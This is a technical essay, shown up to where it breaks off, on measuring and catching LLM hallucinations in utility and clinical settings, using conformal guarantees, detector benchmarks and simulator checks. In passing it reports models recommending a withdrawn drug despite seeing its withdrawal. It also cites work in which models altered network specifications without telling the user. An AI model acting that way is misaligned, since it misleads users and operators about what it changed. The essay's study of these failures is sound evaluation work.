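A risk-coverage curve shows what a utility gains when its system abstains. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Ranking the answers by confidence and lowering the threshold step by step traces the curve. If the sixth, ninth and tenth of ten ranked answers are wrong, risk rises from zero at 50% coverage to 30% at full coverage.

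| Coverage | Wrong answers released | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A utility that tolerates a risk of 15% could answer 80% of these questions. In Niu and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, accepting only responses without flagged spans cut the risk by more than half for the two weaker models but reduced coverage to 73%. The curves of two detectors can cross, so the better detector may differ between utilities.

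### When hallucinations are rare

Because precision depends on how common hallucinations are, a hospital or utility needs a measured rate. The largest count by clinicians comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). It covers 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of consultations with family doctors, most of them mock. GPT-4 wrote the clinical notes in nearly all the experiments. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, the doctors found 191 (1.47%) that were hallucinations, meaning the transcript didn't support them. They judged that 84 of these could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

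At that rate, 10,000 sentences contain 147 hallucinations and 9,853 good sentences. A detector with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches about 118 of the hallucinations and raises about 493 false alarms. Its precision is 118/(118 + 493), or about 19%. For a base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2%.

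The base rate of hallucinations varies widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% in published work. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found rates of 23% to 25% in four models that summarized reports of clot-removal operations in stroke patients. Studies may count hallucinations in different units, but applying each rate to 10,000 sentences shows how the base rate affects the same detector.

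| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 118 | 493 | 19% |
| 24% | 1,920 | 380 | 83% |
| 61.6% | 4,928 | 192 | 96% |

Even the 1.47% figure averages over quite different conditions. In one of the 18 experiments clinicians wrote the notes, and in another GPT-4 had to repair a deliberately bad note. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

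A precision of 19% can still be useful if a reviewer reads the flagged sentences. The reviewer checks about 610 sentences instead of 10,000, and only 0.3% of the remaining sentences are hallucinated. But the detector misses 29 hallucinations, of which about 13 would be serious if they resemble the rest.

Deleting the flagged sentences automatically is much riskier when the base rate is low. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests either flagging or suppressing statements with low confidence, but each good sentence deleted becomes an omission. Asgari and colleagues judged 16.7% of GPT-4's omissions serious, compared with 44% of its hallucinations. If those shares applied here, deleting all 610 sentences would remove about 52 serious hallucinations and create about 82 serious omissions. These estimates are rough because a sentence that GPT-4 included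 may matter more or less than one it left out. The system would need to send the flagged sentences to a clinician or use a much stricter threshold.

### Reasoning and strict false-alarm rates

A strict threshold can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same detectors in two modes, one where the model wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and one where it gave the verdict at once. The score in both modes was the probability that the model gave to "FAIL" rather than "PASS" as its verdict.

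One study tested hallucination detectors on HaluBench, which combines six sets of questions with source texts, so a hallucination here is an answer that its source text doesn't support. The study measured accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, and recall at a threshold that flagged at most 1% of good answers.

| Detector | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, no reasoning |
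|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx, 8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx, 70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| QwQ, 32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 85.0% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| K2-Think | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |

Reasoning raised every detector's accuracy but lowered its recall at the strict threshold, though only by about one point for K2-Think. The gap closed quickly as the limit on false alarms rose. For the smaller Lynx model, recall with and without reasoning was nearly equal at 3% false alarms, and at 5% it was higher with reasoning (60.5% versus 59.0%).

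The cause appears to be overconfidence. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of the verdict. In cases that ended as false alarms, this probability rose steadily towards 1 as the reasoning went on. When a good answer scores near 1, the threshold has to be extremely high to avoid flagging it, and many real hallucinations then score below the threshold.

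The effect isn't universal. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 70.6% with reasoning and only 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%, and across the datasets the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Running both modes takes more compute than running either alone, but it avoids having to guess which will work on a new set of documents.

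Most of the HaluBench examples come from HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers, so the averages are a weaker guide to performance on harder material. On FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, the smaller Lynx model caught only 5.0% of hallucinations with reasoning and 7.8% without. The larger model's recall and AUROC on FinanceBench are identical to the smaller model's. This looks like a copying error, which makes the larger model's averages slightly uncertain.

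Stated confidence did even worse in a related test where QwQ classified texts as safe or unsafe. At a 1% false-alarm rate, using the probability of the verdict as the score gave an average recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. When QwQ stated a confidence from 0 to 100, average recall was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and recall was zero on several datasets. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so many texts share a score and no threshold can separate them.

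The next table applies the results for the smaller Lynx model to 10,000 sentences with a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Clinical sentences may be easier or harder to judge than HaluBench's answers, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Setting | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 122 | 1,705 | 7% |
| Reasoning, 1% false alarms | 52 | 99 | 35% |
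| No reasoning, 1% false alarms | 68 | 99 | 41% |

A clinician who has time to check only 200 alarms cannot use the most accurate setting. At the strict threshold, both modes miss more than half of the hallucinations.

A utility would also have to set its threshold in advance, on its own labelled examples. With 500 good answers, a limit of 1% allows five false alarms. The threshold therefore depends on a few high scores, and the false-alarm rate in use could easily be 0.5% or 2%.

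### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a limited sample to set a threshold with a proven average success rate. The split version uses a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to build the model. Suppose a utility has 99 past answers about feeder limits, along with the correct figures. It scores each answer by its error in megawatts and sorts the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 12 MW, the utility reports each new answer as plus or minus 12 MW, and that range has a 90% probability of containing the true limit.

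The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It is no larger than the 90th smallest old error exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has probability 90/100.

In general, let r₁ to r_n be the calibration scores, with higher scores for worse cases, and let a be the error rate the utility accepts. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, r_(k), where

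k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If no two scores are equal, the new score satisfies

P(r_new ≤ r_(k)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − a

Because k is rounded up, the probability can exceed 1 − a, but by no more than 1/(n + 1). The argument holds regardless of how the model works or how good its scores are.

The size of the calibration set limits what a utility can promise. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score to use, so a 99% target needs at least 99 cases and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the long-run success rate of a particular threshold varies around the target. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 999.

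### Removing claims until the target holds

A paragraph cannot be given as a range in the way a limit in megawatts can. For text, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make the answer less specific by deleting claims. An answer is correct if a reference, such as an expert's answer or a set of trusted pages, entails it. More possible references would entail an answer with fewer claims, much as a wider range contains more possible limits, and every reference entails an empty answer.

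One system has GPT-4 split an answer into claims and score its confidence in each, then deletes the claims with the lowest scores. To calibrate the system, people label the claims in a set of past answers.

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies the harbour | 0.95 | true |
| It starts at the eastern substation | 0.90 | true |
| It can carry 300 MW | 0.70 | false |
| It is an overhead line | 0.60 | true |
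| It entered service in 1987 | 0.30 | false |

To remove every false claim from this answer, the system has to delete all claims scored 0.70 or lower, including the true one about the overhead line. The answer's calibration score is therefore 0.70. The utility calculates a calibration score in the same way for each of 99 past answers and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.82. The system then deletes every claim scored 0.82 or lower from new answers. By the argument above, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims, as long as the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones.

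The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the threshold would then be so high that the system would keep little text. The methods in the earlier sections still matter because a better detector lets the system keep more true claims at the same error rate.

Mohri and Hashimoto report raising the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, 78% to 93% on short factual questions, and 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. One in five biographies still contained an error. A stricter target would lower that rate but remove more text.

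### Conformal retrieval

The same idea can be applied to the passages a RAG system retrieves. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen, 2026) combines a conformal filter on retrieval with a detector that uses the model's attention.

For each calibration question, a keyword search returns ten passages with scores. The researchers label a passage correct if it comes from the right document and, for one dataset with long documents, also overlaps enough with the reference answer. They then set a score threshold so that about 90% of the correct passages pass. For a new question, the language model receives only the passages above this threshold.

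The calibration uses only correct passages, so it controls recall, the share of correct passages that pass the filter. The paper describes this as a 90% guarantee that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source, but that is a claim about precision, which the calibration doesn't establish. Suppose a search returns 100 correct and 900 wrong passages over many questions, and the filter keeps 90 of the correct ones and 300 of the wrong ones. It meets its 90% target, but only 23% of the passages it keeps are correct.

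Even the recall guarantee can fail when the search is poor. As a check, Geissler and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one passage passed the filter, which they expected to be near 90%. It was 91.1% on Natural Questions, a large set of general questions, but only 75.8% and 61.4% on two sets of financial questions. For the financial questions, the search often returned no correct passage in its top ten. The calibration scores then cover only the correct passages that the search found, which are not representative of all correct passages.

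The filter improved the answers on some datasets and made them worse on others. The table shows the average consistency of the model's answers, as judged by GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA, questions from experts | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| DelucionQA, car manuals | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| eManual, electronics manuals | 78.4% | 69.2% |
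| TAT-QA, financial reports | 65.3% | 49.7% |

The two sets of manuals are the closest match to a utility's documents. The filter made no difference on one set and clearly worsened results on the other. Geissler and colleagues recommend checking the diagnostic on each collection before relying on the filter.

Their second stage examines the answer. While the model writes, the system records how much attention each head gives to each passage, relative to its attention to all the retrieved text and the answer so far. A logistic regression then uses these ratios, averaged over the answer, to predict whether GPT-3.5 would label the answer consistent. This needs an open model, here Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

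The detector's AUROC reached 0.77 on questions from the same group of datasets as its training examples, and dropped by up to 16% on other groups. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, and the share of inconsistent answers it detects depends on the threshold. The 0.77 therefore does not support the claim in the paper's summary that the detector has up to a 77% chance of detecting an inconsistent answer.

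A version of the detector that also used attention to the question and the system's standing instructions reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the weaker version, because the stronger one may have learned, for example, that financial questions tend to get bad answers. That choice is sensible for a system that will be used in different domains. Neither version has a conformal guarantee, so even where the filter's guarantee holds, it doesn't cover the final answer.

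### What the guarantee assumes

Exchangeability is the premise most likely to fail in practice. Suppose the utility calibrated its system before it removed the line near the harbour feeder. Answers based on the old manual were true then, so calibration did not set the threshold to delete them. If the removal made every answer from one chapter false, and a fifth of the questions are about that chapter, the share of correct answers drops from 90% to 72% while the threshold stays the same.

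A small change to the software can also invalidate a threshold's guarantee. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote 25 notes with 9 hallucinated sentences. When it first had to extract a list of facts from each transcript, a step meant to improve precision, the notes contained 54. A threshold calibrated on the first version would have had no guarantee on the second. A utility would have to recalibrate with fresh labels whenever it changed the model, the prompt, the search component or the documents, and also whenever its network changed, which a log of software updates would not show.

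The promised rate is also an average over all questions. Suppose the system correctly answers 98% of 500 routine questions but only half of 100 questions that arise in emergencies. It has 540 correct answers out of 600, exactly 90%, even though half its answers in emergencies are wrong. The utility could calibrate the two groups separately if it recognized in advance that they differ and had enough labelled emergency questions.

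The labels determine what is guaranteed. Mohri and Hashimoto allow any definition of entailment, whether the judge is an expert, a paid annotator or an automatic fact-checker. If the utility's annotators compare claims with the manual, the system can guarantee that 90% of its answers agree with the manual, and the answer of 150 MW counts as a success. A guarantee about the feeder's real limit requires labels from measurements or from a simulation of the present network. Labeling mistakes also weaken the guarantee. If the annotators missed an error in 5% of the answers that pass, a nominal 90% is really about 85%.

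Finally, the proof counts an empty answer as correct. A system that deleted everything would meet any target, so the rate means little without the share of answers and claims that survive. If a system with a 90% target leaves 40 of 100 answers empty, all ten permitted errors could fall among the other 60. An operator reading only those 60 would then find an error in one of every six.

Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. An answer might correctly state that a feeder can carry 150 MW with a nearby line in service, and that this line is now gone. If the second claim scores just below the threshold, the system deletes it and leaves a claim that is true but depends on a condition that no longer holds.

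## Errors that text-level detectors miss

The thresholds and guarantees above depend on a detector's scores and on the labels used to test it, and either can be wrong. Some of the resulting failures are easy to fix, but fixing others requires information that no text-level check has.

### Labels that flatter a detector

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers must know which test answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers use ROUGE-L, which compares each answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean of the two, and researchers commonly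 count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

Suppose the reference answer to the feeder question is "78 MW".

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Label | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "150 MW" | 1 | 0.50 | correct | wrong |
| "The harbour feeder can carry 78 MW" | 2 | 0.44 | correct | right |
| a 20-word sentence that gives 78 MW | 2 | 0.18 | hallucination | right |

The wrong answer scores highest because it is short and uses the correct unit. A correct answer is mislabeled if it is twelve words or longer.

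*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such labels distort test results. It compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning. Three people also labelled 200 answers, deliberately chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. In this sample, both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. ROUGE-L did better across all the answers, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with 63% to 73% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, depending on which model wrote the answers.

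They then tested the same detectors with both sets of labels. The table shows AUROC averaged over three sets of factual questions. EigenScore and effective rank both measure how widely a model's activations vary.

| Detector | Llama 3.1, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
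| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

A detector that reads activations ranked first for both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy ranked first with the better labels. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for average token probability with Mistral on one set of questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The team calculated that percentage by dividing the difference by the lower number; relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%.

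Answer length explains part of the distortion. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, so a detector will appear to work if it just gives long answers high hallucination scores. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times, AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Answer length is also somewhat informative, since wrong answers tended to be longer even with GPT-4o-mini's labels. When the models first saw five example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Developers who advertise a new detector should therefore show how much it outperforms a word count, using labels that people have checked.

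### From one task to another

A detector that works on trivia may not work on summaries. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) across 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| Task | Best detector | Its AUROC | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
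| Question answering | PRISM | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | PRISM | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | PRISM | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | MIND | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Science problems | PRISM | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Programming | EigenScore | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Using software tools | SAPLMA | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Reading in several languages | SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.65 |

PRISM, MIND and SAPLMA are classifiers that read the model's hidden states, but this didn't guarantee a good result. For the smallest model, detectors that use internal states averaged 0.659 over all tasks, slightly below those that use token probabilities (0.665) and those that see only text (0.661). Every detector had difficulty with summaries, where the best AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.70 for all four models. The comparison leaves out source-checking classifiers such as MiniCheck and LettuceDetect, which might do better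 on summaries.

These figures may overstate how well a trained detector would transfer to new tasks. Li and colleagues divided each dataset into training, validation and test answers, so the trained classifiers had apparently seen examples of every task. A utility that bought a detector trained on trivia would be using it on a task it had not seen.

The same method can give different results on the same model in different tests. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Llama 3.1's answers in Janiak and colleagues' test but 0.63 on question answering in OpenHalDet. Both tests used labels from GPT-4o-mini, but the questions differed, and OpenHalDet sampled five answers per question instead of ten.

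A detector can also rank answers backwards. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from four very small models. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy and a language-model judge, gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. Reversing the scores fixes this in a benchmark, but on a new task, users need labelled answers to know whether to reverse them. OpenHalDet's results may hide the same problem. Its main comparison contains more than 500 AUROC values, many barely above 0.5 and none below. Weak detectors would normally score on both sides of 0.5, so Li and colleagues may have reversed the scores that ranked answers backwards.

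Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, cite their own earlier work on summaries of clinical text, in which general-purpose detectors also failed on clinical hallucinations. Detectors based on language models did generalize to real clinical errors after training on fact-controlled data, in which the researchers determine which facts are present. MiniCheck similarly trains on documents that differ by a single removed sentence. A utility could take real manual pages, remove or change a rating, and train the detector to notice. The clinical team was assessing its own method, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence.

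### False alarms in a cardiology audit

Most tests of fact-checking systems assume that the claims a verifier flags are errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked this assumption by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims. A search fetched five passages for each claim about the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the verifier, labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.

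The team tried four search setups and ran each three times. The first kept tables whole, while the other three split many of them into single recommendations or rows. Two of these three also searched only the guideline, or the guideline section, that the team had used to write the question.

| Search setup | Claims flagged | Real hallucinations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
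| Split tables | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Split tables, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Split tables, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Of the 606 flagged claims, 284 contradicted the guidelines and were real hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so these flags were clear verifier errors. Another 50 were correct according to some other source and did not directly contradict the guidelines. The last 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

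Masimov and colleagues attribute the verifier's errors to the number of judgments it has to make from five short passages. It must decide whether a passage concerns the same kind of patient as the claim, and whether two different wordings or units mean the same thing. It must also detect contradictions that arise only because the splitting step separated a claim from its context. Suppose a manual rates a feeder at 150 MW in winter and 120 MW in summer, and an answer correctly gives 150 MW for winter. If the splitting step drops "in winter" and the search returns the summer rating, the verifier will refute a correct claim.

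Restricting the search to the right section should remove some such passages, and precision rose, but only six more of the same number of flags were real hallucinations. A deployed system would also have to identify the right section itself.

Checking the flagged claims with a second model helped more. GPT-5.4 rechecked all 606 against the same passages and refuted 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first verifier had flagged. Raising an alarm only when both models refuted a claim would have increased precision from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 18% of the real hallucinations that the first verifier caught. The two models made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they were given the same passages.

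False alarms introduced new errors here because the system acted on them. GPT-5.4 rewrote each refuted claim up to three times, stopping once the verifier no longer refuted it. After grouping repeated flags, the team had 75 distinct claims that the verifier had refuted in error. Rewriting made 15 of these correct claims wrong. In the final answers, the verifier still refuted 49 claims that really were wrong, and 17 of those errors came from the rewriting. Passing flagged claims to a clinician would avoid this, but with about two flags for every real error, it would take a lot of the clinician's time.

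### Errors that the verifier accepted

In a single run, the same verifier also missed most of the errors. Each setup flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed. Combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, and each run costs less than two cents, so repetition is affordable. The true recall is probably lower, because the 59 include only errors that the verifier flagged at least once.

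To look for errors the verifier missed, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, so the team weighted the result and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That equals about 452 errors among the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 the verifier caught, and about one undetected error for every four of the 1,920 answers from all runs.

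As their main result, Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error and that the system reduced hallucinated content about tenfold. The 1.7% covers only errors that the verifier still refuted at the end, so it leaves out every error the verifier had accepted. The tenfold figure compares 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. Counted in claims throughout, the drop is from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold.

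The five accepted errors were all small departures from the guidelines. One answer, for example, gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute when the guideline gives 170. Wrong numbers made up 25 of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, more than any other type. The team estimates that a simple check of numbers and recommendation verbs against the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five accepted errors. A utility could easily add such a check for megawatts and kilovolts.

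Disagreement between detectors is another useful sign of error. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the internist found three of those 11 wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims in the review. Eleven claims are too few for a precise rate, but a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the disputed ones.

### Confident errors

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. A model can make such errors even when it has the right information.

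In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose best answer used to be a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn worldwide in 2004 because of its heart risks. With web search and extended reasoning on, ChatGPT-5.3 found and acknowledged that rofecoxib had been withdrawn, but still chose it as a treatment for osteoarthritis.

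Osama and colleagues conclude that the association learned in training overrode the search results. Alternatively, the exam format may have led the model to try to pick the answer that an examiner would once have marked correct. A few conversations can't show which explanation is right. Either way, repeated sampling might well produce rofecoxib every time. Comparing the answer with the search results might not help either. A checker that accepts a claim if any one document supports it would accept this answer based on an old trial showing that rofecoxib relieves arthritis pain, whatever the other documents contain.

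Their remedy checks only the drug's current legal status. After the model answers, a second prompt extracts the drug and the condition, and a third searches the web for bans and safety alerts. If the search finds either, the model has to choose again or decline, with up to three retries. This cut unsafe recommendations by about 53% across the open models they tested.

However, the test can't show how often the system blocks good recommendations. The expected answer to every question is a drug with a regulatory problem, so a program that refused everything would make no errors. To measure this, the researchers would need similar questions about safe drugs. Also, some of the drugs have only a warning and remain legal, so recommending one isn't always a mistake.

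### Errors of order and cause

An answer can be false even though every claim a checker extracts from it is true. Suppose the utility's log records that a crew removed the line on 3 March and that operators raised the feeder's load on 5 March. An assistant writes that the operators raised the load and the crew then removed the line. The log supports both claims in this sentence, but splitting them discards the word "then", which is the false part. An investigator who relied on the answer would wrongly conclude that the operators couldn't have known about the removal when they raised the load.

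Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, classify flawed or incomplete chains of reasoning as a separate type of medical hallucination. They gave models case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had them put each patient's clinical events in order, interpret laboratory results and list possible diagnoses. Physicians labelled each faulty passage in the answers with the type of error and a risk level from none to catastrophic. Because the physicians had the whole case, they could catch events in the wrong order that a claim-by-claim check would miss.

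Step-by-step reasoning and web search both reduced hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' tests, but many remained. Retrieval helped less when a model had difficulty reconciling the retrieved text with what it had learned.

Treating the order of events as a separate claim, such as "The crew removed the line after the operators raised the load," helps detect errors in that order. A classifier can compare the claim with the dates in the log. Causal errors are harder to detect. If an answer attributes an overheated feeder to the extra load, the log may confirm both the load and the heat without establishing that one caused the other.

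Reasoning isn't always harder to check than recall. On the mathematics problems in OpenHalDet, the best detector for each model reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, about the same as on ordinary questions. Those problems have a single correct result, unlike most explanations of why a feeder overheated.

### Evidence that is wrong

When a document is wrong, an answer copied accurately from it passes every comparison with the source, as 150 MW did with the old manual. The opposite happened in the cardiology audit's 37 version mismatches, where the verifier flagged claims because they followed a different edition of a guideline from the one in the collection. If a hospital kept an old edition in its collection, the same verifier would accept outdated claims and flag current ones. Anyone who can alter the documents could cause the same failure deliberately, so access to them also needs protection.

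Checking dates and version numbers can catch some of these errors. Searching official notices, as with banned drugs, can also catch some because regulators publish withdrawals. But when removing a line lowers a feeder's limit, nobody outside the utility publishes a notice. If the utility hasn't updated its own records either, no text states the new limit for a detector to find.

### What a detector can learn from examples

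Many of the detectors above learned from labelled errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could succeed if it saw only true statements. In the paper's mathematical model, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements that a language model can produce. The language model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

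The detector isn't given K, but it has a list of candidates for K (L₁, L₂ and so on). It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates. After each step it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

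Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucinations can be detected from true examples alone exactly when a learner could eventually identify K, the set of all true statements, from such examples. A learner that has identified K can check each of the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can use it to identify K by running it on each candidate set as if that set were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains a false statement, and the examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true one. The learner chooses the first remaining candidate on its list, which is eventually K.

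In 1980, Dana Angluin established when a learner can identify K. Each candidate must contain a finite set of statements that no strictly smaller candidate fully contains. Few collections of candidates meet this condition.

A toy version of the feeder shows how detection fails. The statements are "The feeder can carry 1 MW", "The feeder can carry 2 MW" and so on. The limit is 1 MW in the first candidate, 2 MW in the second, and so on without end. One more candidate has no limit. The language model claims that the feeder can carry any load, which is a hallucination in every candidate except the one with no limit.

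The detector first receives only the 1 MW statement, repeatedly. The limit may really be 1 MW, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. Then the 2 MW statement appears and repeats until the detector makes the same guess again, then the 3 MW statement, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is true and the feeder has no limit. The model is then correct, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong guess and never settles. A record of loads that the feeder has carried safely, however long, cannot show where its limit is or whether it has one.

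The result depends on the list of candidates. If engineers know that no feeder can carry more than 1,000 MW, only finitely many candidates remain, and detection becomes possible from true statements alone. Detection also appears possible for the paper's own example, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right set. The paper's claim that no detector exists for these candidates therefore appears to be mistaken, but the theorem doesn't rely on the example.

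A second theorem shows that detection becomes possible when the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. For each statement labelled false, the detector checks whether the model can produce it. If so, it classifies the model as hallucinating. This works for every countable list of candidates. In the toy version, a single statement labelled false, such as "The feeder can carry 79 MW", is enough.

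Neither theorem predicts how well a practical detector will perform. The first rules out a detector that is eventually never wrong, but SelfCheckGPT needs no labelled errors and still does much better than chance. The second assumes that somebody eventually labels every false statement the model could make, and it doesn't specify how many labels would be enough in practice. It therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on RAGTruth will detect a new kind of error.

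Both theorems also concern whether a model ever hallucinates, but an operator needs to know whether a particular answer is false. Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts and assume that all labels are correct. They see their results as support for training with human feedback. Better support comes from experiments such as the one on RAGTruth, where training on labelled errors made a weaker model better at detection than a stronger one.

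For a utility, the most limiting assumption is that K never changes. Each change to the network can make some of the labels wrong, and correcting them takes new measurements or calculations.

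## Checking answers with a domain simulator

A simulator check simulates the system and compares the result with a claim or a proposed action. It can check answers that no document contains yet, such as a feeder's new limit after a utility removes a line. For electricity networks, the usual simulation is a power flow, which calculates the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, loads and generators connect) and the power on every line.

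### The steps

1. Extract the quantity or action from the answer, with its unit, its place in the system and any conditions.
2. Translate it into simulator inputs, such as a load of 150 MW at the harbour bus.
3. Run the simulation.
4. Compare the result with the claimed value, allowing a tolerance, or with an operating limit.
5. Accept the answer, repair it or reject it.

A language model often does the first two steps, and it can make mistakes there too. *PFAgent* (2026), which describes an assistant for power-flow studies, cites earlier work in which general-purpose models invented technical details and changed the network's specifications without warning the user, even in simple simulation code. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues point out that code can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.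 They also argue that stating physical requirements in a prompt can't replace numerical checks.

A simulation can also finish properly and show that a design is unacceptable. In *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026), language models adjusted a valve in DWSIM, a simulator of chemical processes. A repaired design passed only if the solver converged, meaning it settled on a solution, and the outlet pressure met its target. The software also linked each result to the version of the design that produced it, since a later edit makes the result out of date.

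A repaired answer must be simulated again because the repair can cause new problems. Mallard, the air-traffic agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), simulates all aircraft plans forward and resolves the earliest conflict. It then simulates the airspace again, since the fix may have removed later conflicts or created new ones.

### The harbour feeder

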